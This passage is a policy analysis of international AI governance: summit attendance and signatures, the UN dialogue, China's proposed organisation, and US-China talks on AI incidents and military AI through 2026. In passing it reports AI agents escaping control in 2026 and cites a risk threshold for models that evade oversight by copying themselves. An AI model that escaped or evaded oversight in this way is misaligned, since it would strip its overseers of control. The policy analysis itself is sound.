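| Shanghai, July 2026 | China | More than 1,400 guests expected | – | President | Agreement to found a cooperation organisation: 29 countries | US and all other Western countries |

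### What the counts measure

Attendance and signature counts are not comparable from one summit to the next. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' session at Seoul, and 27 countries and the EU as adopting the statement. Nine of those 27 countries, including Italy, Kenya and Chile, are not on the list of participants. They may have joined online or agreed to the text by correspondence. Asia Business Daily's *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability* also gives an attendance of 19, but Velasco and colleagues write that Seoul brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley.

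More countries attended the Paris summit than signed its statement. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* reports that Australia attended with more than 90 other countries. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) mentions participants from over 100 countries, but that figure includes companies, researchers and campaigners. Counts of the signatories also differ. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counts 58 countries, Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories, including the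 Vatican. Late additions probably explain most of the difference. On any of these counts, around 30 countries attended without signing, and the press wrote about two of them.

The same thing happened at Seoul on a smaller scale. Brazil and Ireland joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Seoul list. Mexico and New Zealand are on the Seoul list but were not among the original Bletchley countries. Only China's absence attracted attention, though the list alone is no more evidence that China refused to sign than that Ireland did.

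Governments also tend to decide whether to sign before anyone travels. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) told delegations that all of them had voted to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so events at the summit cannot explain the EU's signature. Voting had begun on 5 February, and officials extended it twice.

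A signature shows that a government found the text tolerable, but it is poor evidence of enthusiasm, because a country without a frontier developer gives up nothing by promising to watch frontier models closely. Governments can also use a signature for other purposes. China's ambassador in Seoul cited the Paris signature in a post as a sign of his country's commitment to cooperation. The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* (2025) connects the post with the international argument over a new Chinese model. To learn about a government's motives, a reader has to look at what it said, what was in the text, and what it did next time.

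### China at Seoul

The Independent reported that China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. Beijing does not seem to have given a public reason, and the British co-hosts did not offer one. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says only that Chinese officials, companies and academics attended in person, that China joined the discussions on safety, and that Britain looked forward to China's continued participation.

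The statement's content is one possible explanation. It is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration (full text in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by copying itself without permission. They also planned to share test data and write testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes. China had no real equivalent of these institutes. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest found a Chinese AI Safety Network with little government involvement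 and no Chinese-language website.

Procedure may have mattered as much. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from a Washington think tank. The day before, the leaders of ten other countries and the EU had met online and agreed the Seoul Declaration, in which they promised to protect "democratic values" and supported the G7's code of conduct. The ministers' statement took up the priorities those leaders had discussed, so the hosts were in effect asking China to endorse a continuation of talks they had kept it out of.

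Similarly, China sent a delegation to a separate summit on military AI in the same city that September but did not back the non-binding blueprint, although it had backed a similar text the year before. Fox News' *China opts out of international blueprint* (2024) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the summit, did not explain the decision and pointed to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. China may have declined because it prefers texts that it helped to write.

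China then signed the statement at Paris. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes a high-level but low-key delegation under Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, Xi's special envoy. The signing fits the procedural explanation, since China was no longer a guest for only one day out of two. It fits the explanation based on content equally well, since the Paris statement contained no risk thresholds.

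### Britain and the United States at Paris

Britain briefly explained why it did not sign. A government spokesperson quoted by HCAMag said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. The government also thought it dealt too lightly with national security. The prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign what was in its "national interest", and that it was joining other initiatives at the summit. Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States, but the spokesperson denied knowing why the Americans had not signed.

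Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain why it hadn't signed. The closest it came was Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the summit, in which he said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. If both governments meant what they said, their objections were nearly opposite. Britain wanted more about governance and security in the text, while the United States wanted less governance of any kind. A host who redrafted the text to win back one of them might have pushed the other further away.

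A year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which consisted largely of voluntary initiatives. During the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said that the administration rejected global governance of AI. The United States had therefore not changed its position, and could sign because the declaration committed it to so little.

### The American position on UN oversight

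The United States has explained its objection to a UN role more fully than its refusal to sign in Paris. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US representative argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

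Five months later, an American official still spoke at the UN's Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues identify her as Katie Strickland and report that she emphasised AI adoption and economic growth. The administration seems to accept the UN discussing AI but not supervising it, and its choice to send an adviser instead of a minister reflects this. Attending requires little, and staying away would leave the discussion to others.

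The United States can also oppose UN oversight more easily than most countries can, because it has most of the computing power and nearly all the leading companies. A government with neither may see a UN process as its only chance to influence rules it will have to live with. At the closed discussion in July that Tanner and colleagues summarise, more than one participant described Geneva as the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

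### From safety to development

The summits have covered more subjects with every host. Bletchley had one theme, the safety of advanced AI. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* lists five workstreams for Paris: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust workstream. New Delhi had seven themes, which the Indian government called chakras.

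The hosts made these choices openly. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, opened the Seoul summit by saying that it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". French officials told CSIS months before their summit that safety would be one of five topics. India used its summit to attract business and to show models trained on Indian data and hosted on an Indian cloud. Chatham House connects this with India's wish not to depend on the United States or China.

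On one reading, broader summits attract more participants but produce less substance. The rising totals seem to support this, from 28 countries at Bletchley to about 60 signatories in Paris and nearly 90 in New Delhi. At Seoul, ministers aimed to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but Paris produced no shared thresholds. Chatham House blames overcrowding for the lack of progress expected in New Delhi.

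The totals, however, are weaker evidence than they look. Britain had about 28 countries at Bletchley because it wanted a small meeting, so the later growth partly reflects longer invitation lists. Attendance fell at Seoul, the first summit with a wider agenda, though that summit was designed to be smaller. Paris had a much wider agenda than Seoul, but it lost two signatures that matter more than most. A wider agenda seems to attract countries that build few advanced models but do little to keep those that build many.

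The agenda also shifted to other subjects. In Paris the International Energy Agency announced an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use, and companies joined a coalition on sustainable AI. These are results, even if people who wanted risk thresholds would not count them.

The wider agenda may instead reflect what most countries want. The best evidence for this is that governments prioritised capacity-building in the consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting. Araujo and colleagues noticed the same preference in India in 2024, where people discussing a possible national institute mainly had health, education and farming in mind, though they also accepted that safety mattered. These priorities are reasonable for a country with few data centres and no frontier developer.

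But the hosts widened the agenda, and their priorities do not always match those of their guests. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. India's emphasis on development probably matched what many guests wanted, but France's interest in investment and French industry is harder to present as a global demand.

The two readings are compatible. Demand from governments explains why a host could widen the agenda and still draw high attendance. The trade-off explains what happened to the thresholds, which needed a few governments with technical staff to keep working on them between summits. A host could in principle satisfy the larger group without giving up the smaller group's work, and the proposals for reform start from that premise.

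### The United Nations as a convenor by mandate

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every summit host has had to persuade governments to attend, but the UN did not, because the General Assembly had created the dialogue by resolution. Members had promised one in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. According to Tanner and colleagues, the dialogue was the first international forum on AI at which all 193 member states sat with companies, researchers and civil society.

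The UN has what Wood and Gray call a mandate, but unlike a government's mandate over its own agencies, it carries no penalty for indifference. A member counts as attending whether it sends a president or a junior diplomat. The figure of 193 is therefore close to meaningless as a measure of interest, and the rank of each delegation is more informative.

The UN also cannot choose which governments attend. Britain could leave out 21 EU members at Bletchley and hold a second day without China, but the Secretary-General cannot exclude a government for opposing the meeting's purpose or having nothing to contribute. He cannot keep the subject narrow if the members want to widen it. The Geneva agenda had four themes: opportunities and implications, the divide between countries with and without AI, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. António Guterres added his own causes in his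 opening speech, including controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety and a call for data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

Participants in the July discussion disagreed about the result. Several were optimistic, noting that the UN panel's first report had moved the organisation's attention beyond capacity-building towards safety and security. Others found the debate in Geneva abstract and saw no clear way forward. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, had chosen not to recommend policies because they feared that doing so would politicise the evidence. This probably protects the panel, but it meant the governments in Geneva received an assessment of the problem without a proposal to accept or reject.

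The authority to convene can also run out. The panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. After that, the UN will have to ask its members, including the United States, to agree to any further sessions.

### China's conferences and its proposed organisation

China has held its World AI Conference in Shanghai every year since 2018. China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, presents the 2024 conference, held eight months after Bletchley and two months after Seoul, as the first to focus explicitly on safety and governance. The newspaper reports that Premier Li Qiang spoke and nearly 1,000 foreign guests attended. Li also opened the 2025 conference and spoke about development, safety and international cooperation, according to *World AI Conference Recap*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based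 organisation that works on AI safety.

In 2025 Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement at the 2026 conference. The Chinese government released an action plan with eight areas of cooperation, including computing, open technology and security.

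Each summit host still has to assemble its own guests and find its own successor. A permanent organisation would solve this problem, because with members and a headquarters it can call a meeting whenever its rules allow. If it sits in Shanghai, China will in practice host every meeting, and the members would also be used to AI diplomacy happening there.

So far the membership is modest. Participants in the July discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. Having few African members is awkward because China presents the project as a way to narrow the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. China could try to attract African countries by acting as a resource convenor, but the participants also thought that Chinese help reaches other countries mainly through open models, which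 anyone can download without joining.

At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunities, six more than signed in Shanghai. The United States also planned three grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to track shipments of chips and minerals, beginning in Panama. Several participants still questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan, and many members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

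The organisation China is building in Shanghai competes with Washington more than with the UN or the summits. China signed the Paris summit statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that it also helped to found a "Group of Friends" at the UN on AI capacity-building, which held its second meeting in 2025. China can support the UN's process while building its own organisation, and it loses little if one of them fails. Smaller states may have a harder time. Some participants worried that the American and Chinese groupings would turn AI governance into a choice between two camps.

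### A small technical meeting in San Francisco

In November 2024 the United States convened AI safety institutes and similar bodies from nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US itself) and the EU. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had announced the plan during the Seoul summit, as the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* records.

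The institutes had much in common before they met. Araujo and colleagues describe the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical bodies that concentrate on evaluating advanced models and have no power to regulate. But Britain's had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

None of them could regulate, so none could make major concessions. They compared the results of a first joint test of a Meta model, agreed on a shared mission, and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. This work did not require heads of government, and there was no declaration that a delegation could refuse to sign. The ten leaders and the EU who met online at Seoul had already declared that they wanted such a network, so most of those the American hosts invited had already agreed to the idea. Only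 Kenya had not. Its presence suggests that a narrow technical subject can attract a developing country, although one case does not show that many others would have come.

China was not a member of the international network, so its absence from San Francisco was not a refusal. Even a willing American host would have had trouble deciding whom to invite, because the existing Chinese network had weak links to the government. Three months later, during the Paris summit, several leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) says they framed it as China's counterpart to a safety institute. Foreign institutes then had an organization to contact, but China did not join the international network.

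The network has continued through a change of US administration, but its new name refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Its small membership made the work easier, but also meant that China had not endorsed its tests and methods. A shared testing standard without China would have covered most frontier models in 2024, but would cover fewer as Chinese developers catch up.

### Proposals for redesigning the summits

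Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published a memo through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on how to run the series. They worried about uncertainty. Nobody knew who would host next, and each new host started again with its own guests and agenda. They compared four ways of choosing a host:

- rotation among core members on a fixed schedule, as in the G7
- bidding, in which members vote between candidates
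- rotation between regions, as at UN climate conferences
- joint hosting, as South Korea and Britain did in 2024

The memo recommends rotating the host role between regions, with countries in each region bidding for it two years in advance. Past, present and future hosts would work together, and a small permanent staff would carry knowledge from one summit to the next. The memo also recommends neutral venues, so that the major AI powers will come.

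There were again four options for choosing the guests. The host could decide alone, which is quick but can look like favouritism. A fixed membership with published criteria would give continuity, but a few powerful states might dominate it. The host could add guests to a permanent core, at the risk of tension between core members and guests. Inviting every country would be the most legitimate option but the least likely to produce decisions.

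The memo proposes dividing the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would qualify through criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent or authority over companies that build the most advanced systems, and the leading companies could attend as observers. In Track 2, a much wider group of countries, chosen mainly by the host, would discuss how AI can serve the public. Track 1's members would set its agenda, and the host would set Track 2's.

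The provisional list for Track 1 has 15 countries and the EU. It adds China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates to the 11 participants in the leaders' session at Seoul. The main change from existing practice is that China would join the inner group, after hosts had kept it out twice. Including China would correct what may have gone wrong at Seoul, but the memo does not show that Washington would accept it.

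Another problem with the list is that it includes no African or Latin American country. Because only Track 1 members could host, hosting would never rotate to either region unless the membership changed. Governments there would have a place in the public-interest track, but might well conclude that the important decisions were being made in Track 1.

Velasco, the memo's first author, had argued for a narrower purpose in a separate essay for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. She proposed that the series concentrate on advanced AI, give companies and civil society a real part, and align its agenda closely with the safety institutes. Her strongest argument is that leaders already have the G7, the G20, Davos and several UN events to attend, and will skip a summit that repeats the same conversation. She also argues that a wide agenda divides their attention, and that promises pile up from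 one summit to the next until nobody can keep track of them.

The Oxford memo itself points out a problem with her proposal to rely on the institutes. If the series depended heavily on their network, countries outside it, such as China, might feel excluded and lose interest. A narrow subject can therefore leave fewer important governments wanting to attend, even though it makes the meeting more useful to those that do.

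Chatham House doubts that the main hall is the right place for this work and prefers smaller gatherings. It suggests that states with a reputation for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, could champion what the small meetings produce. This approach improves on the Oxford plan in that nobody has to negotiate a membership list before starting, though somebody must still persuade the US and China at the end. Chatham House also warns that small groups can reproduce the power inequalities that hold back AI governance elsewhere.

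The disagreement between the three is mostly about what the summits are for. Velasco's narrow agenda makes sense if the main value of a summit is making leaders pay attention to advanced AI. A wide summit is fine if the value is in giving many countries a share in the subject, as long as the detailed work happens somewhere else. The two-track plan is meant to serve both purposes at the same summit, which is attractive in theory but would be a lot of work for the civil servants organising it.

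Governments have not adopted any of these designs in full. The New Delhi summit instead had more themes and more guests, and no summit has yet had a fixed core group with its own agenda. The smaller meetings that Chatham House favours take place mostly outside the summit series.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It fits the memo's preference for a neutral venue, and Chatham House lists it among the consensus-builders. But it is not on the provisional list for Track 1, so it could not have bid under the Oxford rules. The UN's second dialogue takes place in New York the same year, so some ministers may have time to attend only one of the two meetings.

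## How the United States and China came to talk officially about AI

The United States and China have also held official talks about AI with each other, without an invitation from a third country. The talks began with an agreement in November 2023, lapsed after a single meeting in 2024, and resumed in 2026.

### The first round, 2023–24

President Biden and President Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, during the week of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco. Both governments' summaries of the meeting included official talks on AI among the results, along with renewed contact between the two militaries and cooperation against the fentanyl trade.

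Officials held the promised talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Washington had already said that its technology controls were not up for negotiation.

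Officials spoke of a second round, but none took place before Biden left office. In Lima in November 2024, he and Xi reached one more understanding, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump became president again in January 2025, and a trade war took up much of the two governments' attention that year. Neither side publicly ended the AI talks, but the talks had no fixed schedule and nobody set a date for another round.

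### The agreement of September 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI and to create a Board of Trade to work out tariff cuts. The AI talks took place in Manhattan on 20 September, during a round of trade consultations. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system there, that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

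China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng under the trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Some news reports shortened this to the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 24 and 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included a dialogue and an incident channel. The table compares that list with the Chinese foreign ministry's text, using the passages quoted by Stan in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue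 and incident channel* (2026) and by The Straits Times.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

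The two texts are almost the same except in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence, but the Chinese ministry kept calling it artificial intelligence. The difference mostly reflects Trump's taste, but it could cause confusion in an emergency. Outside the US government, "super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, whereas the incidents that worry officials involve ordinary agents that already exist.

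Neither government promised to limit, test or delay any AI system, or to report any particular kind of incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, a hack carried out with AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. Michael Kratsios of the White House science office said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

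Haste explains some of the gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, talked to people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. They said time had been so short that the two countries left the specifics for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what remained to be settled:

- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
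- which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a government does not report one
- how to give other countries a say

The second item would turn the channel from a telephone line into an obligation, which makes it the hardest of the three.

### The speech, the summit and the missing session

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, which went further than the September texts. He also warned against illusions about how far American and Chinese interests coincide.

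Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside that year's APEC summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to address AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what they would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

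The leaders' conversation does not seem to have been the exchange promised in September. Bessent had said then that officials would meet again on AI in Shenzhen in November, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as 27 November without naming a source, and said the preparations were going through the trade consultations. No report has confirmed that officials met. If they did, Bessent and He probably led the session, as they had in September, but that is a guess based on how the two governments organised the preparations.

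The Board of Trade's working group on agriculture held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it the following day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Chinese government is evidently willing to publicise working-level talks with the Americans when they go ahead, so a long silence about AI talks would be some evidence that they had not taken place.

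### The understanding on military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed on the military use of AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Its content therefore depends on Bessent's account, which varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and, later in the interview, that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. The first version would rule out an AI system choosing to fire on a single truck without human involvement, but the second might allow it.

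The Chinese summary is more general. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

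| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any" military decision, or only "major" operations |
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement |
| Evidence | Both governments' written summaries | Bessent's interview; a general Chinese line on human control |
| Means of checking | None announced | None announced |

The Lima understanding was easy to agree to, since hardly any leader would want to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. The Shenzhen version covers far more and would require both armed forces to give up more if they took it seriously. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation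 within seconds is involved in the decision but barely controls it, so the change in wording since 2024 weakens the promise.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence dates from 1985, and all three countries had endorsed it before, so it needed little drafting. A sentence on military AI would have needed new wording that both defence ministries could accept. The lack of one may mean that Trump and Xi discussed the principle without trying to agree on a rule.

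### How rivals meet without an outside convenor

Nearly every step in this history took place at or beside a summit that the leaders were holding anyway. The exception was a separate meeting of specialists in Geneva in 2024, which was never followed by a second. In 2026 the two governments added AI to a series of meetings held mainly to discuss trade. Xi hosted in Beijing in May, Trump in Washington in September and Xi again in Shenzhen, and they expected to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two countries take turns hosting, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union held their 1958 talks on nuclear tests on neutral ground in Geneva.

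Adding AI to the agenda of an existing summit removes most of the difficulty of a first meeting. The delegations are already coming to discuss tariffs, so neither government has to decide whether to accept an invitation to talks on AI. A government that objected would have to ask the other to remove the item, which is more awkward than quietly declining a separate invitation. The burden of attending, C in the earlier decision rule, is close to zero.

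The arrangement also has disadvantages. The treasury secretary and the vice-premier for economic affairs, who are in charge, have many other things to settle. In Shenzhen the leaders had one afternoon and a lunch to cover subjects including AI, trade, Taiwan, drugs and telephone fraud. The AI talks would also suffer from a quarrel over another subject. The trade truce runs out in January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue may lose the meetings it depends on. ABC News reports that the September agreement also included faster work on crisis communication between the two militaries. That could offer another route for the AI channel, although military contacts have broken down before.

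### Chips and minerals as bargaining resources

The most valuable thing Washington can offer Beijing in this field is access to advanced chips. The best AI chip Chinese customers can buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and they need an American licence to buy it. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese firms' use of advanced chips rented in data centres abroad. American officials are divided on how much to sell. WGCU describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring sales and Bessent as more hawkish. Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and could accept selling none.

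China's main resource is its minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could also bring back its controls on rare earths, though that would probably destroy the truce. Each government also has information about its own developers' accidents that the other very much wants, and the incident channel is supposed to let them trade some of it.

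There is no public sign that Washington made chips conditional on attendance, as a resource convenor would. It kept chips out of the AI talks in Geneva and again in Manhattan. The November restrictions came three days before the leaders met, which would have been a strange time for a reward. They don't fit a threat well either, because a government making a threat usually waits to see whether the other side complies before acting. China's ministries protested and the Commerce Ministry spoke of countermeasures, but Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug.

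Chips may have influenced China less directly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so. On this view, Beijing talks about AI partly because Trump wants to and it wants to keep him friendly. Bessent has also said that Chinese firms are ordering few H200s while they build their own chips. If that continues, offering chips of this grade will do less to induce China to talk, and only newer ones would make much difference.

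### Shared alarm or ordinary summit bargaining

The talks have two common explanations. One is that the incidents of 2026, especially the escape of OpenAI's agents, frightened both governments into talking. The other is that AI was a convenient addition to a summit that needed results.

The timing and personnel of the talks fit ordinary bargaining much better than alarm. Officials discussed AI whenever a trade round or a summit came up, the trade negotiators led the talks, and the results were vague enough to announce without conceding anything. Alarm was not the original cause, since the May agreement came before the attack on Hugging Face, and Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement in 2023.

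Alarm is a better explanation for what the two governments discussed. In Geneva they had mostly compared their general approaches to AI risk. By September 2026 they were discussing a hotline and AI agents that get out of control, as one would expect after that summer. Trump's position also changed. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails in case the United States lost its lead, but in November he announced some, saying the technology "may be too super". In between, OpenAI had disclosed how many organisations its agents had affected, and outages in the United States had led Trump to replace his cyber director.

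Even this change may have other causes. WGCU found few concrete results from Trump's trip, so he had reason to announce something new. In Shenzhen that week, he had repeated his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead, which is almost the opposite of alarm.

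Most likely, bargaining determined when the two governments met and who led the talks, and the incidents helped decide the subject. The January deadline may test this explanation better. If the truce fails and the incident channel survives, the governments must value the channel for its own sake.

Official statements show what governments were willing to say in public, and comparing two of them shows what the governments had in common, but they are a poor guide to private motives. Much of their language is routine. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the September exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", and in November China's Commerce Ministry used almost the same words for talks about farm products. Bessent described the military understanding while presenting the results of his own president's trip. The Chinese negotiators who blamed a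 lack of time spoke anonymously to a state outlet and may have preferred that explanation to citing a disagreement.

A government could have agreed to the September texts because it was frightened or only because it wanted a good headline. Concessions are usually better evidence of how much a government wants something, but they don't help much here because neither government has yet made any for the sake of AI talks.

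### Must the two powers begin, or can middle powers?

A strong agreement would require much more than a hotline. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. By the paper's estimate, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would prohibit training at a scale that companies have already reached.

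The proposal would have the United States and China lead as the first two members of an executive council. Scher and colleagues argue that these countries do most of the frontier development, so a halt that left either out would soon fail. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both halted, they estimate it would take perhaps a couple of years for someone elsewhere to catch up, unless the two countries enforced the halt worldwide. They argue that the two together could get nearly every other state to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and security guarantees, or by imposing sanctions if those offers failed. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

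This argument is convincing about who must eventually take part, but weaker about who must go first. Supporters of middle powers (states with some influence but no claim to dominate the field) can point to Britain, which brought American and Chinese officials together to discuss AI safety at Bletchley two weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to hold their own talks. Nuclear diplomacy offers a more complete example. Ireland, a small neutral country, began pressing the United Nations in 1958 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. The text of a treaty still had to wait for the United States and the Soviet Union, which presented identical drafts in 1967. The treaty opened for signature the next year.

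Middle powers can also prepare the technical work. The chip suppliers among them have some leverage, but using it alone against Washington or Beijing would be risky. The 2026 talks also weaken the case for middle powers, because the United States and China resumed them without anyone's help. Bletchley may not have caused the 2023 agreement, which came at a leaders' summit two weeks later, because such summits normally take longer than that to prepare.

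The record so far suggests that middle powers can help start a discussion when the United States and China are not talking, but are less necessary once regular summits resume. They might be needed again if the trade truce fails. The Chinese account of the unfinished business included a larger role for other countries, while Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that Washington would rather keep the talks bilateral.

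## Unofficial meetings convened by scientists and institutes

Scientists and research institutes can also bring Americans and Chinese together when their governments are not talking. In 2022 China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, as the former diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Sarah Beran, who was then the top China official on the National Security Council, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that American officials used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about what renewed military talks might cover and at what level they might be held. The officials then took these ideas into formal channels, and in 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

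### Why governments let scientists meet

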